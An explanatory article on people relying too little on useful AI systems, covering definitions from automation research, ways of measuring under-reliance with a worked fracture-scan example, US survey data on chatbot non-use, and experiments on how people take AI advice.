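# Under-reliance on beneficial AI systems: what it costs and how to design for appropriate reliance

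## What does it mean to rely on an AI system too little?

Under-reliance on an AI system means not using it, or rejecting its advice, when relying on it would have led to a better result. The problem predates present-day AI. In fieldwork published in 1988, the organisational researcher Shoshana Zuboff found that some paper mill operators rejected newly installed automated controllers, which undermined the gains the controllers could have brought. One operator used to judge a boiler by its sound, by smell and by the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable working at a distance from these cues. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) retells the case in a review of how people come to trust machines.

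Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance. For instance, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse, the older name for under-reliance, is the neglect or under-use of automation. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how people will then perform, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine.

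Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and whoever set the alarm is often at fault. Suppose a diagnostic tool catches 99% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. If one patient in 1,000 has the disease, then among 100,000 patients the tool flags 99 sick people and 4,995 healthy ones, so about one alarm in fifty is real. Staff who learn to dismiss these alarms, as most people would, will also dismiss the real ones, even though the tool detects nearly every case.

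Abuse can also lead to disuse in a less arithmetical way. Zuboff's (1981) *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* describes a computer system for debt collectors. Its designers built in the knowledge of a manager with thirty years in collections, along with the manager's belief that people no longer want to work. The system assigned accounts at random, so collectors could not get to know a debtor, and it kept sending new work however much they finished. The collectors could hardly refuse to use it, so some entered fictitious data, and their managers were puzzled that monthly revenue did not match the high productivity figures.

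### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which people conflate in everyday speech. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, such as engaging an automatic controller or acting on a system's diagnosis.

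Lee and See explain how trust leads to reliance using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. A person first forms beliefs about a system from experience, gossip or what a display shows. Those beliefs shape the person's trust, an attitude that involves feeling as well as judgement. Trust then helps to form an intention to rely on the system, along with workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the system and the person's confidence in their own skill. The person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow.

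So people can trust an AI system and still not rely on it. A hospital doctor who thinks highly of a diagnostic tool may decide it isn't worth the effort if it runs in a separate program and the doctor has to retype the patient's data. On a busy night, the same doctor may intend to consult the tool but run out of time. Raising the doctor's trust would not help in either case. People may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers.

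How strongly trust drives reliance is less certain than the model implies. Much of the early evidence comes from simulated plants, where volunteers chose between manual and automatic control. In one such study by Lee and Moray, a time-series equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. But *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports that volunteers in these simulations seldom switched a subsystem between manual and automatic control within a session, even after it failed. A well-known 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray found that operators used the automation they trusted and rejected what they distrusted. Other researchers repeated the experiment in 2021 and got data inconsistent with the original, and the replication catalogue FORRT lists their attempt as failed in its entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*. Asking people how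 much they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for observing whether they use it.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust corresponds to what the system can do. A radiologist who expects a tool to be right on seven scans in ten, when it is right on nine, has too little trust in it. (Model calibration is a separate matter: how closely an AI model's own stated confidence matches how often it is right.)

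Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a clinic gives a diagnostic tool with 95% accuracy nearly the same weight as one with 70%, its trust has poor resolution.

Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Trust has low functional specificity when, for example, someone catches a chatbot inventing a book reference and then refuses its translations too. It has low temporal specificity when someone who gave up on a chatbot two years ago over its arithmetic still judges today's version by the old one.

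Trust can be well calibrated on average and still have poor specificity. Imagine a chatbot that is right 95% of the time on translation and 65% of the time on legal citations. A user who expects 80% on both is right about the average but will check translations too much and citations too little. People can judge parts of a system separately. In the process-control experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This is probably harder with a chatbot, because translation, arithmetic and legal questions all go through the same text box.

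### Refusing a system and overruling it

People can under-rely on an AI system by never adopting it, or by using it but overruling it in individual cases when it is right.

Zuboff's fieldwork includes an example of each. The failure of uptake was at a bank that installed a system to do routine credit calculations for its analysts. The bank's technologists saw it as relief from the most mechanical part of the job, but six months later none of the twenty analysts had used it. They felt that it intruded on their "brain" work, and one asked why a machine should do an analyst's thinking. In the other example, a data analyst at a large bank used the computer every day but did not trust it. She kept parallel records and reworked most calculations by hand, so a report took almost twice as long as it should have. She had some reason for doubt, because the system sometimes mangled or lost her data.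 Zuboff gives no error rates for either system, so calling these cases under-reliance assumes that the computers did the calculations at least as well as the analysts.

The two levels differ in what people can learn afterwards. Lee and See describe a loop in which people do not use a system they distrust, so they see little of what it can do and their trust does not grow. Two people who start with slightly different levels of trust can therefore end up with one using the system all the time and the other never using it. A doctor who reads a tool's diagnosis and rejects it can at least compare it later with the biopsy. When a system acts rather than advises, people have to use it to learn how it behaves. An operator can see what an automatic pump controller does only by letting it run the pump.

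Experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that people doing the same task can rely on an automated aid too much or too little, depending on how the choice to rely on it arises. Students saw some 200 slides of terrain, each for about three quarters of a second, and had to decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A "contrast detector" also assessed each slide, and in one study the students saw its result before answering. They erred on 27% of the slides where the detector was wrong and 13% of those where it was right, which the researchers interpreted as a tendency towards misuse, or over-reliance.

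In other studies, students saw the detector's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. Among students who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. The researchers attributed the difference between the studies to when students saw the detector's answer. But the studies also differed in the choice they offered. One asked for a judgement on each slide, while the others asked for a single all-or-nothing choice, so people who take individual suggestions may still decline to rely on the system as a whole. Distrust was only part of the students' explanation. In one experiment, 23% justified their choice by saying that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

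### The four outcomes of advice

To classify a single decision, a researcher needs to know what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice. Otherwise, a person who follows the AI looks the same as one who had already reached the same answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out this confusion in work on language models. On a yes-or-no question, advice that agrees with the person's first answer reveals little. When the two disagree, one of them is right, and the person either switches to the AI's answer or keeps their own. Under-reliance is keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls "incorrect self-reliance".

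| First answer | AI advice | Person switches | Person stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Appropriate reliance means switching to the AI's answer when it is right and you are wrong, and keeping your own answer when the reverse is true. Under-reliance and over-reliance have to be measured together, because a person can avoid the first by always switching and the second by never switching. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured both in teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

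Such rates have different denominators, and this matters more as systems improve. The students with the contrast detector erred about twice as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. But a detector that is right on 90 slides in 100 offers 90 chances to reject good advice and only ten to accept bad. If the reported rates held for that detector, the students would make about twelve errors against good advice and three in line with bad. A result that looks like over-reliance as a rate can be mostly under-reliance as a count. (The section "How can under-reliance be measured?" gives the formulas.)

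Using the table also requires hindsight, which is convenient in a laboratory but less fair to the person deciding. A doctor who follows a tool with a 95% record on a case where it happens to fail counts as over-relying, though following it may have been sensible. Dzindolet and colleagues avoid this problem with a second definition. A rational decision maker relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses, and disuse is failing to rely on it then. This definition takes into account how bad each kind of error is. If a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, following a warning can be right even when the warning is probably false. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, adds a condition about knowledge, describing under-reliance as rejecting useful AI despite credible evidence of its performance. By that standard, the 81% who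 bet on themselves were under-relying, since they had seen the scores. It is harder to say whether Zuboff's credit analysts were, because nobody seems to have shown them any scores.

### Why the aim is a match and not maximum trust

Trusting a good AI system more is sometimes the right remedy for under-reliance. Suppose a doctor working alone is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an AI system is right on 90, and that the doctor is right on six of the ten cases the system gets wrong. The two then disagree on 22 cases, and the system is right on 16 of them. The doctor would get 80 cases right by ignoring the system, 90 by always following it, and 96 by telling good advice from bad every time. Blind trust therefore provides 10 of the 16 possible additional correct answers. A doctor who sometimes overrules the system does better than one who always follows it only if more than half of those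 overrulings are right.

The argument fails when the system is worse than the user. If it were right on only 70 cases, the doctor who always followed it would get ten fewer right than without it. Whether raising trust helps or harms depends on how accurate the system is compared with the user, and many of the things that raise trust have no connection with accuracy. Lee and See cite studies in which a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and in which cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust an interface more. Changes like these would increase the use of a bad diagnostic tool as readily as a good one. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, for example by showing how a system has performed in the past and how that performance depends on the situation.

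A rising number of users is weak evidence that under-reliance has been solved. Irlenbusch argues that use alone doesn't show whether reliance is calibrated, and that some resistance to AI expresses principled concerns, such as those about agency or dignity, rather than error. Lee and See argue that the most capable systems are often the hardest to understand, so a simpler, less capable one may sometimes lead to better decisions because people can tell when to rely on it.

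## How can under-reliance be measured?

To find out what someone would have decided without an AI system's advice, researchers usually use the judge-advisor design. A person (the judge) answers a question alone, sees the answer of an AI system (the advisor), and then answers again. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) traces the design to a 1995 paper by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley on how people take advice.

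He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, ran a typical experiment of this kind. They gave 249 people difficult logic questions with four possible answers each. After choosing an answer, people saw the same question again with the AI's choice and could keep or change their own. The AI was right on four of every six questions. The researchers disabled the submit button for the first 30 seconds to stop people from clicking through without thinking.

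### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The common measures are easiest to compare on a single example. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each judge whether each of 100 scans shows a fracture. For each scan, the doctor answers, sees the AI's answer, and answers again.

| Doctor's first answer | AI advice | Cases | What the doctor does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | Keeps the answer | 65 |
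| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 8, stays in 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | Stays in 4, switches in 1 | 4 |

The doctor alone is right on 70 scans and the AI on 85. With the AI's advice, the doctor is right on 77.

The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's. Here it is 84%, but that overstates the doctor's reliance, because the doctor and the AI already agreed on 75 scans before the doctor saw any advice.

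The switch fraction leaves those cases out. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer, here 9 out of 25, or 36%. This is closer to what we want to know, but it doesn't show whether the doctor switched in the right cases. If all nine switches had been to correct advice, the doctor would have finished with 79 right answers. If five of the nine had been to wrong advice, the total would have been 69, which is worse than having no AI. The agreement fraction and the switch fraction would be the same either way.

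For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a buyer values a house at £300,000, an AI system values it at £400,000 and the buyer settles on £325,000, the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. (The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis prints this fraction upside down, so anyone who copies it will get 4 for this buyer.)

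Whether 0.25 is too low depends on how accurate the buyer and the system are. Suppose that neither tends to guess too high or too low and that their errors are unrelated. If the buyer's typical error is twice the system's, the best weight is 0.8, and the buyer shows automation neglect, which means giving an AI prediction less weight than its accuracy warrants. If the system's typical error is twice the buyer's, the best weight is 0.2, and 0.25 is slightly too high.

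### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that take account of who was right:

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start.

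The doctor's relative AI reliance is 8 out of 20, or 0.4, and their relative self-reliance is 4 out of 5, or 0.8. Adding the 65 scans that the doctor and the AI both got right gives a final score of 65 + (0.4 × 20) + (0.8 × 5) = 77. Always following the AI would have given 85, and telling good advice from bad every time would have given 90. The doctor falls 13 points short of 90, with 12 lost to under-reliance and one to over-reliance. Raising relative AI reliance from 0.4 to 0.6 would add four right answers, while raising relative self-reliance from 0.8 to 1 would add only one.

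The same doctor can look over-reliant if a measure ignores the doctor's first answers. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares these measures with an older convention, which counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance, whatever the person first answered. By that convention, the doctor over-relied on 11 of the 15 scans the AI got wrong (73%) and under-relied on 12 of the 85 it got right (14%). But on ten of those 11 scans, the doctor had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

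Casolin and colleagues also describe an odds ratio for "detrimental algorithmic aversion", which Federico Cabitza and colleagues devised. It divides the odds of wrongly keeping an answer by the odds of rightly switching, both calculated over all cases. Higher values mean more reluctance to take good advice. For the doctor, the ratio is (12/88) / (8/92), or about 1.6. The section "What is lost when a useful system is set aside?" describes another metric, used in studies of AI as a second opinion in medicine.

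Schemmer and colleagues tried their two measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Among those who saw the AI's advice without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. The researchers concluded that people were good at resisting incorrect advice but severely under-relied on correct advice.

The two figures look different when both are expressed as switching rates. These people switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 28% of the cases where it was wrong and they were right, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. Because they mostly kept their first answers, they scored high on one measure and low on the other. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI, distinguished a little better, but still not well. They switched to right advice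 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time.

The measures can also rest on very few cases per person. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the AI gave correct advice on four questions in each batch of six. Someone who had already answered two of those four correctly had only two chances to benefit, so their relative AI reliance for that batch had to be 0, 0.5 or 1. Averages over many people are more informative than one person's score.

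### Why reliance and decision quality are different things

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers need to report both how people rely on the AI and whether they make better decisions with it, because the same accuracy can result from very different behaviour.

They sort final decisions by whether the person adhered to the AI's recommendation or overrode it, and whether that was correct. The AI's own accuracy is the share of correct adherence plus the share of wrong overrides, since a wrong override is a case where the AI was right. Final accuracy is the share of correct adherence plus the share of correct overrides. Subtracting one from the other gives a simple rule:

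Final accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides

The doctor overrode the AI 16 times, correctly in 4 cases and wrongly in 12, and so finished eight points below the AI.

Now suppose a hospital tests two new designs for the tool. The first leads the doctor to follow the AI every time. The second helps the doctor notice the AI's mistakes, so that they keep all five of their right answers and accept good advice in 15 of the 20 cases. Both designs raise accuracy from 77 to 85. With the first, the doctor contributes nothing and will follow the AI just as readily if it gets worse. With the second, the doctor overrides the AI ten times and is right in five of them. The two designs would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

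Measuring reliance without accuracy is no better. If the doctor kept all five right answers and accepted good advice in 17 of the 20 cases, they would still under-rely on the AI in three. But they would get 87 scans right, more than either the doctor or the AI would alone.

Schoeffer and colleagues study a different set-up, in which the person sees the AI's recommendation from the start. They chose it because in many real decisions people make no separate judgement before the AI gets involved, and because people who have committed to a first answer may cling to it. If they do, the judge-advisor design creates some of the under-reliance it measures.

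There is some evidence that asking for a first answer changes behaviour. A paper by He and colleagues lists it among the techniques that researchers have used to reduce over-reliance, so it can alter the reliance it is used to measure. In a 2021 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and some had to make a prediction before seeing the AI's. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that the people who answered first relied on the AI at closer to the ideal rate, though they were slightly worse at telling which advice to follow. Asking for a first answer therefore does not always make reliance worse, but results from studies that ask for one are not interchangeable with results from studies that don't.

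### Relying at the wrong rate or in the wrong cases

That reanalysis comes from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They were troubled by a contradiction in earlier studies. People with AI advice often did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet when researchers traced the errors, they mostly found people accepting wrong advice. The doctor in the example fits this pattern under the older convention, with a score between 70 and 85 and an apparent over-reliance rate of 73%.

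Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, which for the doctor is 36%. They imagine an ideal decision maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. The appropriate level of reliance is how often this decision maker follows the AI. A person who follows it less often than that is under-relying, and one who follows it more often is over-relying.

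Four scores are needed to separate the two kinds of loss:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it. In the example it is 85.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision maker's score. It is 90 if the scans contain enough information to tell good advice from bad every time.
- The restricted benchmark is the best possible score for someone who sides with the AI exactly as often as the doctor does. With nine switches, all of them to right advice, it is 79.
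- The doctor's actual score is 77.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the restricted benchmark. Here it is 11 points, lost by siding with the AI too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the restricted benchmark and the actual score. Here it is two points, lost by switching in the wrong cases. The doctor used one switch on a scan where the AI was wrong, which lost a right answer and left one fewer switch for a scan where it would have helped. To compare different tasks, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is five points here, so the losses become 2.2 and 0.4.

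The split matters for choosing a remedy. This doctor mainly needs to follow the AI more often, and might do so after seeing how accurate it has been on past scans. A doctor with a large discrimination loss would need help telling which recommendations to doubt.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people over-rely. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision maker would have, but this barely reduced their performance. Most of the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers.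 An experiment like that can hardly show people and AI together doing better than either alone, however people behave.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. With hotel reviews, for example, researchers cannot tell from the data how often the AI is right on reviews exactly like a given one. If they treat the observed results as known in advance, they give the ideal decision maker the benefit of hindsight and set the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues used this upper bound for their main results, then grouped similar cases to get a lower bound, and say their conclusions held. I still trust the direction of their findings more than the exact size of the discrimination losses.

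### When rejecting right advice is sensible

All measures that compare answers with the truth depend on hindsight. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance. In strategy-graded reliance, people are instead graded on whether they followed the source that was more likely to be right, given what they could know.

Judging reliance by outcomes and judging it as a strategy can lead to opposite conclusions. If a specialist is right on 95% of scans and a tool is right on 70%, with unrelated errors, they will disagree on about 320 of every 1,000 scans, and the specialist will be right on 285 of those. If nothing about a scan reveals which of them is wrong, the specialist should ignore the tool every time. That means rejecting correct advice on the other 35 scans, so the specialist's relative AI reliance is zero. This is the worst possible under-reliance when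 judged by outcomes, even though ignoring the tool is the best strategy available.

The hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. Their AI was right on 86% of reviews in general, but they chose reviews on which it was right only half the time, so that participants would see plenty of wrong advice. Participants were right on about 55% of these reviews before seeing any advice, and the researchers did not tell them how accurate the AI was. Unless they could tell good advice from bad, following the AI more often would have slightly lowered their scores. It is therefore hard to call their reluctance a mistake, even though their low relative AI reliance suggests it was.

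Grading strategies requires more information than grading outcomes. A researcher has to estimate how likely the person and the AI each are to be right on a given kind of case, and consider how much harm each kind of error does (see "When is it reasonable not to rely on an AI system?"). The size of the difference in accuracy also matters. Someone who is right 70% of the time loses very little by rejecting a tool that is right 71% of the time, but loses a lot by rejecting one that is right 95% of the time. For this reason, Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs rather than in numbers of errors.

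### What the studies leave out

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure reliance on AI. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in April 2026, ten used the older convention, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used that of Cabitza and colleagues. Sixteen reported accuracy and 13 reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance under that name. The reviewers conclude that the field has somewhat overlooked under-reliance.

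The term "under-reliance" can refer to different rates. The doctor in the example rejected correct advice 12 times. That is 60% of the cases where switching would have helped, 14% of all cases where the AI was right, and 48% of all initial disagreements, the denominator Raees and Papangelis give in their appendix. Anyone comparing rates from different papers should check the denominators first.

The participants are also unlike most of the people whose reliance matters. Twenty of the 22 papers used lay people or online crowd-workers, and seven used a simulated AI. In Eckhardt and colleagues' larger survey, 47 of 71 studies recruited crowd-workers and only nine recruited relevant experts. A crowd-worker who loses a few cents for a wrong answer has less reason to resist bad advice, or to seek good advice, than a doctor treating a patient.

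A bigger gap in the laboratory measure is that it leaves out whether people use a system at all. In a judge-advisor experiment, the advice appears on the screen every time, even for people who would never open the tool at work. Suppose the doctor opens it for only half of the 100 scans, and that these are typical of the rest. Their relative AI reliance on the scans where they see advice is still 0.4. But over all 100 scans, the AI could have corrected 20 mistakes and corrects only four, so the overall rate is 0.2, half the laboratory figure.

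Laboratory studies are also poorly suited to detecting abandonment, because most measure one-off interactions. Schemmer and colleagues gave people no feedback on their answers during the main task, so no participant could have seen the AI fail and stopped using it as a result. To study abandonment, researchers need records of who opens a system, for which cases, and when they stop. Such records rarely include what the person would have decided alone, or whether the system would have been right on the cases where it wasn't used, so researchers can use them to detect disuse but rarely to tell whether it was a mistake.

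Under-reliance is even harder to measure with chatbots. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that the judge-advisor design requires a clean separation between the person's contribution and the AI's, which a long conversation doesn't have. A user may take a chatbot's outline, reject its argument and rewrite its sentences. The paper suggests tracking how much of the output remains in the final draft and how that changes from one turn to the next. It also proposes defining under-reliance as failing to achieve a goal without the model when relying on it would have worked. That definition covers people who never open the chatbot, but applying it requires finding out what would have happened if they had. Researchers can estimate the average effect of access by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group, but not the effect on any one person.

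## How common are refusal and under-reliance?

About half of American adults do not use AI chatbots, and 60% of these non-users cite lack of interest as a major reason. Among people who are shown good AI advice, the rejection rate varies widely. In the experiments described below, quiz teams that were unsure of their own answer rejected good advice about 1% of the time, while students who were sure of theirs and saw the AI's answer without any reasons rejected it about 75% of the time.

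### People who do not use chatbots

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults whether they ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% said yes and 51% said no. Pew's figure for 2024 was 33%, but the two are not strictly comparable. Gottfried and colleagues note that Pew's earlier question was whether people had ever used a chatbot, and that it asked only those who had heard of them.

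Pew then offered the non-users five possible reasons and asked how much each one applied.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 44% |
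| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | 85% |

Non-use therefore does not always reflect distrust. Non-users could give several reasons, but for more than half of them, doubts about accuracy were a minor reason or not a reason. Non-users who called these doubts a major reason make up about 23% of all adults.

Lack of interest is harder to interpret, because it is not always under-reliance. A retired person with nothing to ask a chatbot loses nothing by avoiding it, but an equally uninterested shopkeeper who spends every Sunday writing letters to suppliers may be losing several hours a month. Pew did not ask non-users what they could have used a chatbot for, so its figures cannot separate these cases.

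Most non-users do not expect to start using chatbots soon. About 40% said they were not at all likely to use one in the next 12 months, and another 27% said not too likely. Only 20% thought it at least somewhat likely, and the rest were unsure. Roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use a chatbot, compared with about four in ten or fewer of those under 50.

The number of non-users also depends on what counts as use. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, so at least 11% of adults read AI output without using a chatbot. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people whether they had used AI tools for each of eight activities, such as writing something or analysing data. Only 27% said they had never used AI tools.

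### Low trust and the wish for a human reader

In a Quinnipiac telephone survey of 1,397 US adults in March 2026, 3% said they could trust information generated by AI almost all of the time, 18% said most of the time, 49% said only some of the time, and 27% said hardly ever. These answers had barely changed since April 2025. Over the same period, the share of people who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%.

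Low trust of this kind may be reasonable, because the question covers every AI system and every sort of information. Someone who relies on a chatbot for translations but checks its legal citations could answer "only some of the time" and might never reject a good answer.

Another Quinnipiac question comes closer to under-reliance, because respondents were told to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, only 3% said they would prefer to rely solely on the AI, while 14% preferred solely a human and 81% preferred both.

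The 81% cannot count as under-reliance, although Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interpreted it as a sign of low trust in AI. A patient who wants both has agreed to let the AI read the scan, and Quinnipiac's question didn't specify whose reading would prevail if the AI and the human reader disagreed. The outcome of those disagreements determines whether the human reader helps or harms. For the doctor in the first section's example, overruling the AI only when it was wrong would give 96 right answers out of 100, while overruling it in every disagreement would give 80, no better than having no AI.

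The 14% who wanted only a human are a clearer case, since they would give up a reading they had been told was more accurate. The share was 20% among people with household incomes below $50,000 and 8% among those above $200,000. Some people who wanted only a human may have reasons unrelated to accuracy, which the section "When is it reasonable not to rely on an AI system?" considers. Both polls cover only the United States, so their results may not apply to countries where people have more or less confidence in AI.

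### What people do with advice they can see

Recent experiments do not support the idea that people are generally reluctant to take AI advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to a chatbot with a good or bad record. In the first three, students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot and could change their answer after each conversation.

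The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against each student's own answer.

When students got no feedback, the chatbot's record made almost no difference. It persuaded them in the fifth conversation 90% of the time if it had been right in the first four, and 89% of the time if it had been wrong. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 95% and 61%. Reliance was high from the start and fell mainly when students learned that the chatbot had been wrong.

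The students had been least sure of their answers to those fifth questions, so they had little reason to resist the chatbot. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot argued for a wrong answer. Without feedback, it still succeeded 38% of the time if it had been right every time before and 48% of the time if it had always been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the rates were 67% and 21%.

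The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with the participant, the AI changed the participant's mind 83% of the time and the human 50% of the time. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. The AI may have changed more minds because its arguments were better, as its messages were about four times as long. Still, recognizing the AI didn't put many participants off.

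The third experiment also found some of the most severe under-reliance in the recent literature. Some students saw a one-line answer from the AI, with no reasons, instead of a conversation. The table shows how often students who disagreed with the AI's answer and got no feedback switched to it in the first four rounds.

| Form of advice | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
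|---|---|---|
| One-line answer | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

Students who saw only the one-line answer rejected correct advice three times out of four. Feedback did not solve the problem. When the AI's one-line answers were always right, and students learned this after every question, 32% followed the advice on the first question where they disagreed with it and 28% on the fourth. Rejecting it at first was understandable, because the researchers had picked questions on which the students felt very sure, but by the fourth question the students had seen the AI proved right three times.

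Many older studies of AI advice gave people only a label or number, whereas present-day chatbots can give arguments for their advice. These studies may therefore overstate how often people reject a chatbot's advice and understate how often they follow it when it is wrong.

### Confident teams and experienced tutors

*AI, Take the Wheel* describes quiz matches in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams, each with two AI teammates per game. On some questions, the humans agreed on an answer, saw the AI teammates' proposals, and then gave a final answer. The under-reliance rate of 3.9% mentioned earlier is based on 998 cases where the team's first answer was wrong, and the over-reliance rate of 1.7% is based on 666 cases where it was right.

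The second rate looks reassuringly low partly because of its denominator. In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one AI teammate agreed with the humans' right answer, so the humans had little reason to abandon it. In the 62 cases where neither AI agreed, teams gave up the right answer 12.9% of the time. Under-reliance nevertheless cost more answers overall, about 39 against 11. (The two denominators add up to more than the 1,440 decisions the study recorded, so these counts are approximate.)

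Teams missed 16.9% of their chances to correct a wrong answer when they felt sure of it, but only 1.1% when they felt unsure. The confident cases were less than a fifth of the total but accounted for about 30 of the 39 misses. Teams did worst when one AI teammate backed their wrong answer and the other had the right one, missing 20 of 31 chances (64.5%). A second AI opinion can therefore increase under-reliance on the first.

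The matches also showed whether people stop using a system altogether. On other questions, an AI teammate could answer for the team without asking, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams that considered an AI teammate unreliable could mute it for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on.

Their timing was not as good. Compared with the best choice in hindsight, 73% of mutings came too late and 18% too early. The early ones came nearly ten questions too soon in 20-question games, so a team that muted an AI teammate after a couple of embarrassing answers could lose half a game's worth of useful ones. The ninth team, a strong one, muted so readily that it would have done better never to mute its AI teammates.

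Experienced people can under-rely on AI even when they know no more about the task than anyone else. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise here meant specific praise that recognised effort, so "good job" didn't qualify. After a short training module, everyone judged 20 examples without AI and 20 with each of four versions of an AI tool, which was right on 16 of every 20.

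The table shows how often people answered wrongly on examples where the AI was right.

| What participants saw | Tutors | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI verdict | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| AI verdict and written reasons | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| AI verdict and highlighted text | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| All of these | 16.0% | 8.3% |

Tutors made more of these errors than lay participants with every version of the tool, and the difference was statistically significant for three of the four. Chen and colleagues call all such errors under-reliance, but they did not record people's answers before they saw the AI's verdict. The first row roughly indicates how many errors people would have made without it. Compared with that row, the verdict alone reduced errors by about two-fifths among lay participants and by less than a fifth among tutors.

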